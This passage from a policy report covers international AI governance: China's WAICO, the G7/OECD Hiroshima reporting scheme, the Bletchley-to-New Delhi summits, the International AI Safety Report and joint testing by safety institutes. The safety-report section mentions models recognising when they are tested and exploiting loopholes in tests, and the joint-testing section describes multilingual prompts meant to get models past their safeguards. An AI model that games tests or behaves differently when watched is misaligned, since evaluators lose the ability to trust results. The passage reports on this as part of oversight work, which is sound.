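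China's decision to build the organisation outside the UN is also hard to reconcile with the official account. In 2023 China supported talks within the UN framework on a new institution. But WAICO is, in the foreign ministry's description, "an independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Developing countries already have a majority in the General Assembly, so they did not strictly need a new body to have a voice. Magliveras's explanation doesn't depend on bad faith. He thinks the UN has failed to do its job on AI and newcomers will naturally try to take over that job. He also calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state", and says its promoters are aiming at Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America, with little concern for the West.

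He also mentions the Russian analyst A. Sytnik's theory that WAICO could be an offshoot of BRICS, which issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. WAICO's membership fits this theory poorly, because India, a founding member of BRICS, has not joined and most of the signatories do not belong to BRICS.

Commercial interest explains more of the agreement than either side of the debate tends to admit. The platform for matching supply and demand would bring together countries that want AI and countries that sell it, and the main seller among WAICO's signatories is China. By Xinhua's figures, China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 and included over 6,200 companies. Support for open-source AI also suggests a commercial motive. The Shanghai government put "major deals" ahead of "global ties" in the headline of its report on the conference.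 The United States and Japan also want foreign customers for their AI, so China is not unusual, and buyers can benefit too.

The training places show why the two readings are hard to separate. An official from a Zambian or Cambodian ministry who spends a month in Shanghai learning to regulate AI will come home better able to do the job, as China promised. The official will also have learned from people who work with Chinese law, which requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and may copy parts of that law because it is familiar. A syllabus would be better evidence of China's intentions than more speeches, particularly if it showed whether trainees also study European or Brazilian law.

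## What the G7 process has led to: published reports by AI developers

Between February 2025 and November 2026, 44 organisations filed 60 public reports on how they manage the risks of AI, in response to a questionnaire that the OECD wrote to monitor the G7's code of conduct. The OECD's full online list includes a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro, but no Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine leading AI developers, of which only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on the OECD's list.

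### How the monitoring works

In 2023 the G7 promised to find ways of monitoring developers, and in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, its members asked the OECD to design one. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society groups, and tested it on 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The organisations ranged from developers of advanced AI to firms that specialise in auditing it. The pilot tested the questionnaire and did not measure how safely the organisations were working.

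The scheme opened on 7 February 2025. An organisation fills in the questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and there is no further monitoring. It offers participants recognition under a brand named after the process, but warns that this does not certify compliance with the code. The scheme has no penalty for a false answer or for not filing, although a company that misled customers or investors in a public report could face claims under national law.

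### The questions, and two ways of answering them

When the OECD revised the questionnaire in 2026, it kept the seven sections. The table compares the OECD's original, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, with its successor, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

| Section | What it covers | Questions in version 1 | Numbered questions in version 2.0 |
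|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification | Classifying risks, testing, learning from incidents | 8 | 6 |
| 2. Risk management and security | Safeguards, data quality, copyright, privacy, protection of model weights | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency | Public documents on what systems can do and on training data | 5 | 6 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | Who is responsible, staff training, handling of incidents | 8 | 5 |
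| 5. Content authentication | Telling users about AI, labels, watermarks | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Research | Work on safety and on social and environmental risks | 4 | 2 |
| 7. Human and global interests | Education and projects for public benefit | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 39 | 31 |

All but one of the original 39 questions were open-ended. One of these open-ended questions was how organisations test whether a model is fit to leave development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. They had access for several months to versions of the model at different stages of training. OpenAI added that the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo, had helped to test its models.

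This answer is concrete, but it describes effort rather than results. OpenAI did not state how often the testers got GPT-4o to misbehave or whether their findings delayed the launch. It referred readers to the model's system card, the technical document published with a release, for details. GPT-4o was 11 months old when OpenAI gave this answer.

Anthropic answered the same question in one sentence, which directs readers to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers seven of the eight questions on risk identification this way and the eighth with "yes". Keeping a single page up to date is sensible for a company that faces several disclosure schemes, and the page may well be more detailed than OpenAI's answer. But Anthropic can edit the page at any time, so a reader in 2027 will not be able to find out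 from the report what the company was doing in April 2025.

### What the first reports showed

Nineteen organisations had filed reports by late April 2025, and the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names them. One more report followed. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, written by Perset and Fialho Esposito for the OECD and published in September, summarises section by section what the organisations wrote about themselves in all 20 reports. The total was 25 at the end of the year, the figure given on a later OECD web page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

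OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early analysis of the first 19 reports, found that large technology firms assessed risks to society as a whole and used more advanced methods, while smaller organisations concentrated on problems in their own sector. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. Many organisations used red-teaming, and several used AI tools to test other AI systems.

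Content labelling was further behind. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few large companies were trying out watermarks or cryptographic signatures. The G7 code asks for such labels where feasible, so companies reporting on themselves had every reason to overstate their progress. That makes this unflattering finding more credible than most of the others.

Some of the OECD's broader conclusions go further than 20 reports can support. *G7 AI transparency reporting* states that investment in AI safety is growing and that transparency "is becoming a norm, not an exception". The reports cannot show growth because there was no earlier round to compare them with. They are also a poor guide to what is normal, because organisations that already disclose a lot are the most likely to volunteer.

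It is also hard to tell whether the code changed anyone's behaviour. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that the companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company would describe a test in the same words whether it introduced it to satisfy EU law or for the G7. The best sign of an effect, though modest, is that several participants told the OECD that filling in the form had clarified who was responsible for what and had got their technical staff, lawyers and executives talking to one another.

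### Comparing the answers, and checking them

The OECD's case for the scheme is that if many companies answer the same questions, customers can compare suppliers and governments can see which practices are becoming common. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* argues that standard disclosures create "a baseline of accountability" even without legal force.

Version 1 did not deliver much of this, according to the most thorough outside study. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people, and interviews. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. A customer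 comparing two suppliers could easily find that one report covered specific models while the other covered only company-wide practices.

Checking the reports was even harder because most organisations did not clearly separate existing practices from plans and trials, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, though they had the staff to answer in detail. The researchers partly blamed the form, because many of its questions were about whether an organisation did something, not how.

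The study's survey is weaker than its analysis of the reports. Respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey cannot show how well known the scheme is in general. About half had heard of it without knowing it in detail, which is not impressive for people already in AI circles. The study's independence is also open to question, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, give money to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study is favourable to the scheme overall, and these ties are a reason to give its criticisms more weight than its praise.

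Participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports because they say it would punish honesty. A company that disclosed ten incidents could indeed rank below one that disclosed none. But without some comparison, a careless company with a well-written report gets as much credit as a careful one. Outsiders such as the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks, rank the companies anyway. The institute gives them letter grades, and its reviewers consider, among other things, whether a company has filed a G7 report.

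Bogen and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which companies would state which parts of a report an outsider had audited, who the auditor was and what they found. That would help readers more than a ranking, because they could see which claims no outsider had audited.

### Version 2.0 and the turn to smaller firms

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Tick-boxes have replaced many of the blank spaces. The new version is easier to fill in but not necessarily shorter, because many of the 31 numbered questions have several parts, and the one on cybersecurity has five.

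Each organisation first marks whether it develops models, builds applications on them or just uses them, and then receives recommended questions for that role. The OECD added questions about AI agents, systems that plan and act with some independence, such as whether staff can interrupt them. The form also covers who decides to release a system and on what evidence, which addresses one of the gaps that Bogen and colleagues had pointed out. The questions removed include two about AI projects that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A general question about public benefit replaced them.

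Some of the additions come from the summits that followed Bletchley, so in this respect the G7 process and the summits complement each other more than they compete. A note on risk thresholds refers to commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Two other items, on testing in under-represented languages and on publishing data about how people use AI, come from commitments made in New Delhi in 2026. The form also includes a question about whether any national AI safety institute took part in testing.

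The tick-boxes will make it easier to work out, for example, what share of organisations use independent red-teamers. But a company that hired a consultant for an afternoon can tick the same box as one that gave 100 testers several months. One box on copyright lets a company declare that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of data, which is a legal argument rather than a safeguard. As with the essays, nobody checks the answers.

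The OECD turned to smaller firms partly because few had taken part. Of the 24 organisations that had filed reports by late November 2025, 18 had at least 250 employees. Small firms often build on other companies' models and could not answer questions about training data they had never seen. Participants had asked for simpler forms and separate questions for each role. The OECD also has an economic motive. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said at the launch that wider reporting would "contribute to the adoption of AI across industries".

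This makes the scheme more inclusive, but a transport company that buys a chatbot has little to report on the code's most serious risks, such as help with weapons or models that copy themselves. If most new reports come from such firms, the number of reports could double without anyone learning more about the most dangerous systems.

G7 leaders endorsed the plan for a reporting framework at their 2024 summit in Apulia. Its milestones since then have mostly come alongside other meetings. The OECD launched the framework at the Paris AI summit, which was not a G7 event, and held a session on it in New Delhi in February 2026. It launched version 2.0 alongside a G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris (OECD, 2026). The G7 seems to treat the process as routine work for ministries and the OECD. That has helped the process survive changes of presidency, but it puts little political pressure on reluctant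 companies to take part.

### Who has filed and who has not

The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 so that it could include them in its next review. It published 31 on 2 October and four more in November, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. Sixteen of the 35 came from organisations that had filed before and 19 from new ones. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, have not filed again. The OECD has begun to analyse the new reports in a series of posts, first *Inside AI risk management* and then *Governing agentic AI*.

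French organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, more than those of any other country. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, which suggests that companies respond when their own government takes an interest. No British or Italian organisation has filed a report in either year, though at least one British organisation took part in the 2024 pilot.

The pledges have so far been a poor guide to which organisations file reports. When version 2.0 launched, the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use it. By 19 November, 20 of them had filed. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral were among the 35 that had not, though they may still do so because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Anthropic filed even though it was not on the list.

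The next table covers the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index. The last column shows which of them answered the institute's safety survey in 2026, as a rough test of their willingness to answer such questions.

| Developer | Country | G7 report in 2025 | G7 report in 2026 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (owned by Google) | Yes, from Google | Apparently, from Google | Yes |
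| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | United States | No | No | No |
| Mistral | France | No | No, but pledged | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | No |
| Z.ai | China | No | No | Yes |

Meta and xAI could have filed at any point but chose not to. The absence of Chinese developers is harder to interpret. To file under version 1, an organisation had to be based in a member state of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that had signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so a Chinese laboratory that followed the G7's code had no way to report it. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, answered a 35-question survey from an American non-profit, so at least one Chinese developer was willing to answer foreign questions about safety.

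The same rule shut out organisations from 13 countries in the Friends Group, as Bogen and colleagues pointed out in January 2026. Seven of the 13 joined WAICO six months later, and Serbia is the only other country in both groups. The rule probably did not cause them to join, since few of their companies can have wanted to submit a report to the OECD. But it was an odd way to treat governments that had publicly supported the process. The OECD describes version 2.0 as open to organisations across the industry and does not mention the old restriction. None of the 2026 reports came from the 13 countries.

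### The Friends Group's plan and the AI Academy

The reporting scheme does little to widen access to AI. The G7 side has addressed access mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose action plan for 2026 has separate headings for governance and the "social deployment" of AI. The social deployment section includes the AI Academy, which the World Bank announced in Tokyo in March 2026. The World Bank and Japan's communications ministry are to run courses in Japan for members of the group, covering skills, infrastructure, small AI systems, and applications in local languages. The plan gives no number of places, budget or starting date.

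Japan's aid agency, JICA, ran an online course on AI for the Global South in 2025 and planned a larger one for 2026. It also intends to connect AI specialists with local industries through universities and research institutes that Japan has supported.

Much of the rest describes work participants were already doing. Anthropic's contribution is a list of things it already publishes. Salesforce mentions a free learning platform with more than 6 million users. The UN Development Programme promises to help over 20 countries prepare for AI and to support 14 governments with computing power and training in Africa, which would be a real gain in access. It also promises to mobilise $10 billion and "unlock 40 million jobs" by 2035, but doesn't explain how. The Friends Group deserves credit for bringing these efforts together, though it doesn't fund them.

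The plan's governance activities include workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework. Thailand's foreign ministry agreed to help lead the workshops. Two months earlier, Bogen and colleagues had listed Thailand among the countries whose organisations could not file reports.

China's offer of 5,000 training places is more specific than the AI Academy's because it gives a number and a time period. The academy has the advantage of partnering with the World Bank, which has long experience of funding projects in poor countries and normally publishes documents on them.

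## What the Bletchley Declaration has led to: summits, scientific reports and joint testing

The governments at Bletchley promised to keep meeting, to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI, and to develop their own capacity to test models. All three efforts continue three years later, but not with the same participants in each. China signed the texts of the two most recent summits but does not belong to the network of institutes that runs joint tests. The United States belongs to the network but did not back the latest scientific report.

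### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, close to the six-month target that British ministers had given Parliament. The Paris summit, planned for late 2024, was held in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit followed in February 2026.

| Text | Date | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
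| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 2024 | Not a party | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | February 2025 | Signed | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration in a video meeting without China. They named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals, so the shift away from safety as the main focus began only six months after Bletchley. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement that was more specific about frontier risk than the Bletchley Declaration. They gave examples of severe risks, such as models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons or that could evade human oversight.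 They also wanted to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the statement. Its reasons are unclear, though it had accepted vaguer language about the same dangers at Bletchley.

Companies' pledges in Seoul had more effect in China. Developers of frontier AI promised to publish safety frameworks that set risk thresholds and explain what the company will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese company Zhipu signed in Seoul, and two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the time of the Paris summit, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance published similar commitments with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

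*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, says that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them, and that compliance in the rest of the world was patchy. DeepSeek was also absent when Chinese companies renewed and slightly expanded their domestic commitments in July 2025.

In Paris the main text had 61 signatories, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. They included India, France, Germany, the African Union and China, whose invitation had caused such a dispute in 2023. The text called for AI that is safe, ethical, open and inclusive. Britain, which had started the summits, and the United States both declined to sign, for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.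 Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to the American position. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

All three governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) correctly lists the endorsers as 86 countries and two organisations. Some headlines, such as ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026), counted the two organisations, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, as countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later.

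The declaration drew broad support largely because it requires so little. It contains no concrete commitments and refers to voluntary projects, such as one to pool AI research capacity across countries. Fortune (2026) judged the week strong on investment but thin on binding commitments. Nothing in the declaration would have restricted the American companies that the US delegation had come to promote. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because if the Paris statement was too vague for Britain, the New Delhi one should have been too. Britain may have preferred not to break with the United States both times, but the two countries' choices have matched too few times to prove it.

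### From "safety" to "impact"

The summits' official names reflect the change of direction. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley led to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The names alone would be weak evidence, since a new host always wants its own theme, but the texts changed in the same way. At Bletchley, governments concentrated on what the most capable models might do in the wrong hands or outside human control. The New Delhi Declaration has seven headings. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists sharing AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills among them. One heading covers secure and trusted AI, but even there the declaration presents security partly as a means to other goals, calling it "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits".

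*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. A year earlier, the newsletter AI Safety in China was less favourable about the same trend, saying that the Paris summit had succeeded in promoting development but had failed to match the concrete safety results of Bletchley and Seoul.

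This shift brought the summits closer to what China had asked for in its own initiative. China also sent a more senior delegate. A vice minister went to Bletchley, but Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing went to Paris as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The change of subject was probably not the only reason for the higher rank, because the Paris summit was also a bigger diplomatic occasion, and the United States sent its vice president.

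The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office, its two priorities are using AI for prosperity and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second would make safety a stated priority again. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

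### How the scientific report is made

Every country at Bletchley welcomed a British plan for a report on the state of the science. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its writing and review process. More than 30 people write the report, and over 100 experts contribute in some way. Outside specialists read early drafts of each part. A combined draft then goes to a panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to accept. They make no policy recommendations, and the panel gives only technical feedback.

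Under these rules, no government can strike out a sentence, which protects the report from the bargaining that shapes a summit declaration. Taking part also doesn't commit a government to the findings, so China's nomination of a panel member doesn't show that Beijing accepts them.

Several Chinese experts take part. The July 2025 panel list, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, names Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee. Two of the senior advisers to the 2026 edition, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of the writers, Kwan Yee Ng, works at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer.

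The American government, by contrast, has become less involved. In July 2025 the panel still had a US nominee, a lawyer from the Commerce Department, but the United States is not among the 29 countries listed with nominees in the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that Washington had declined to support the edition. Researchers at American universities still wrote and reviewed much of it, so the report lost an endorsement more than expertise. But American officials, who have jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, now have less reason to treat its findings as their own.

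### What the 2026 edition concludes

The Bletchley governments had been most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and loss of control. The evidence for these risks is uneven.

The report is strongest on cyberattacks. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Companies can use AI to find flaws in their software and repair them, but intruders can use it to find the same flaws and break in, so the outcome depends on who finds them first.

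In 2025, several developers, including Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. Someone with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how much of an obstacle these remain.

The findings on disinformation are milder than the Bletchley governments might have expected. In experiments, AI-written material could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. Outside the laboratory, people had used AI for manipulation, but not yet widely.

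Loss of control was the most speculative of the fears in 2023. The report concludes that AI systems at the time of writing lacked the abilities to escape human control, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This weakens the finding that they lacked those abilities. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result does not show how it will behave in use, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some of these concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

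The report uses evidence published before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so its statement that current systems cannot pose a loss-of-control risk is a judgement about the systems of 2025. By July 2026 Bengio, as co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel, was giving a starker warning. He said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

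Although the summits were broadening their agenda, the 2026 edition of the report covers fewer topics than the 2025 edition. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and cites the Bletchley Declaration in explaining this choice. The politics around the report have nevertheless changed. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "fair access to compute and data", under a heading about equitable access to AI for all.

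### A testing network without China

Governments also promised at Bletchley to develop state-led testing, "depending on their circumstances". Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the summit, and other countries followed. In November 2024 these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Kenya had adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Kenya is also the only member to have signed the WAICO agreement, so a country can belong to the network and also work with Chinese-led institutions.

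The network soon lost some of its American support. The United States was its first chair, but the founding director of the American institute resigned shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. Singer and colleagues report that $3.8 million of the $11 million the United States had committed to the network was due to come through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, though both kept much of their technical work.

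The network dropped "safety" from its name too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* justifies the work largely on the economic grounds that testing builds trust and so leads more people to adopt AI. By February 2026 the British institute, UK AISI, was describing the network's task as strengthening "the science that underpins AI evaluation".

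The new name is less of a retreat than it sounds, because a government needs reliable measurement before it can tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But "measurement" can also mean testing how useful a model is to a bank, and the name does not commit the network to prioritizing severe dangers.

### The joint tests

The network's members have run three joint exercises, mostly to find out whether different institutes can test the same model in the same way.

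In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public sets of questions on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. None of these sets measures whether a model is dangerous. Singapore AISI explains that the teams recorded each choice, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, to see how differences in method affected the scores. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to help make such tools work together.

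These details matter because a government cannot rely on another country's test if a small change in the settings would have produced a different score. Countries have to make their testing methods compatible, a practical form of interoperability, before they can agree to recognise one another's results.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, reports that the second exercise tested safety directly, by measuring how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, and every other member except the United States took part. They tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts that invited the models to breach privacy, assist with violent or non-violent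 crime, infringe intellectual property or ignore their safeguards. Humans and another AI model then graded the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI grader. A developer that tests only in English could therefore miss failures that a Kenyan or Malaysian user would encounter. The network also tested in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute to check the translations.

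The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The same nine members took part, again without the United States. They concentrated on the problems of testing agents rather than on ranking the models. An agent can reach a harmful result through many small steps, so a tester who checks only the final answer may miss what went wrong.

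In 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper records. In an additional paper, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible, except details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

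The network has no power over developers and cannot require a company to submit a model or delay a release. So far it has produced better methods, which are useful to any body that does have that power.

### China's counterpart

China had no official national institute when the network first met, as ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* pointed out that week. Several Chinese groups wanted the role, and Singer and colleagues describe rival organisations in Beijing and Shanghai, as well as websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership had called for a system of AI safety supervision, which some observers took as a sign that an institute would be created.

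The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. It is a coalition rather than a new agency, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. This structure meant the government did not have to choose between rival institutions. Canada, France and India had also built their AI safety institutes out of existing organisations.

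CnAISDA's main job is to speak for China abroad. Its website, quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, describes it as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies. In 2025 it had no Chinese-language website and no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and over 100 staff. AI Frontiers reported that an official from China's powerful economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but its exact place in the bureaucracy was unclear.

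CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. The English version of the document it presented in Paris proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version asks for early warning (预警) but does not mention thresholds. Setting a threshold requires deciding in advance what counts as too dangerous, so foreign readers got the stronger proposal. Still, both versions mention existential risk, which the Bletchley Declaration does not.

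CnAISDA also has views of its own. In a newspaper article at the launch, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's best-known advocate, defended open-source AI against Bengio's warnings, arguing that transparency makes problems easier to find.

CnAISDA has not joined the testing network. The member list that Britain's institute published in 2026 is unchanged from 2024. It does not show whether China applied, or whether existing members would have refused. American policy is one obstacle. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. The listing still allows scientific discussions, but it gives cautious officials a reason to avoid them.

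Some cooperation happens anyway. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, the British institute's software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed that the laboratory's methods and the risks it studied were getting closer to American and British practice. A second version of the framework followed in July 2026, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it along with a set of safety tests from a separate institute in Beijing. Using the same software removes one technical reason for Britain to reject a Chinese result, though Britain might still reject it for other reasons.

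### Was Bletchley the only agreement on frontier risk?

The Bletchley Declaration is the only summit text devoted to frontier risk that China, the United States and Britain all endorsed. The three next signed the same text in New Delhi, where frontier risk was no longer the main subject.

This makes Bletchley unusual, but the agreement was shallow. China and the West agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study it together, but not on how much risk is acceptable or what to do if a model exceeds that level. When ministers took up those questions in Seoul, China did not sign their statement.

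The claim also leaves out agreement among scientists and companies. Chinese researchers helped write and review two editions of a report that treats loss of control as a serious possibility, and seventeen Chinese companies adopted commitments close to the ones from Seoul. Neither the report nor the commitments bind the Chinese government, but the Bletchley Declaration doesn't either. The commitments at least specify what the companies should do, so outsiders could notice if they failed to do it.

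### Was the safety purpose lost by 2026?

The summits themselves have arguably lost most of their safety purpose. The New Delhi summit set no new safety commitments for governments, and neither it nor the Paris summit took the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds much further. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, finds the same change in the G7's language, which moved from early enthusiasm for AI to concern about safety and then to talk of prosperity. The summits' move away from safety is therefore part of a wider change among rich democracies, and India's choice of theme only partly explains it.

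The same claim is wrong about the scientific and technical work. The 2026 report focuses more on frontier risk than its predecessor, and the network went from testing models on school mathematics in 2024 to testing agents for fraud and cyber risks in 2025. Attracting less attention than a gathering of heads of government may have helped this work continue when political priorities changed.

Some countries also gained from the broader agenda. The New Delhi Declaration has three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, and many governments that were absent in 2023 care more about obtaining AI than about the most extreme dangers of models they cannot afford to build. Basu argues that such countries want to work with several powers without choosing between them, and a summit on catastrophic risk alone would have offered them little.

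The withdrawal of American support has done more damage than the change of theme. The American institute is still a member of the network, but it did not take part in the second and third joint exercises, and the US government did not back the 2026 report. The country with the most advanced developers has therefore reduced its involvement the most. Chinese participation would not make up for this loss, because no Chinese institute can get an American company to hand over an unreleased model for testing.

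## Can the three work together? Standards, UN bodies and US-China talks

The backers of the three initiatives could work together by sharing a vocabulary, using the same tests and standards, recognising each other's results, or linking their institutions. So far they share much of their vocabulary and a few standards. They have no agreement to recognise each other's results, and the links between their institutions depend mostly on countries and experts that take part in more than one.

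### Four levels of interoperability

A shared vocabulary is the easiest of these to achieve and commits governments to the least. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the White House said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Trump said the two had discussed the subject without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Leaders can use an undefined term in a speech, but an official would need a definition to decide whether a fault in a hospital's scheduling software was a "super intelligence" incident that the other country should hear about.

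Shared tests and standards let developers in different countries follow the same method, and some already exist. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses British software to test models, and American and Chinese experts sit on the international committee that writes AI standards. The AI safety institutes' joint tests have gone further, but China has not taken part.

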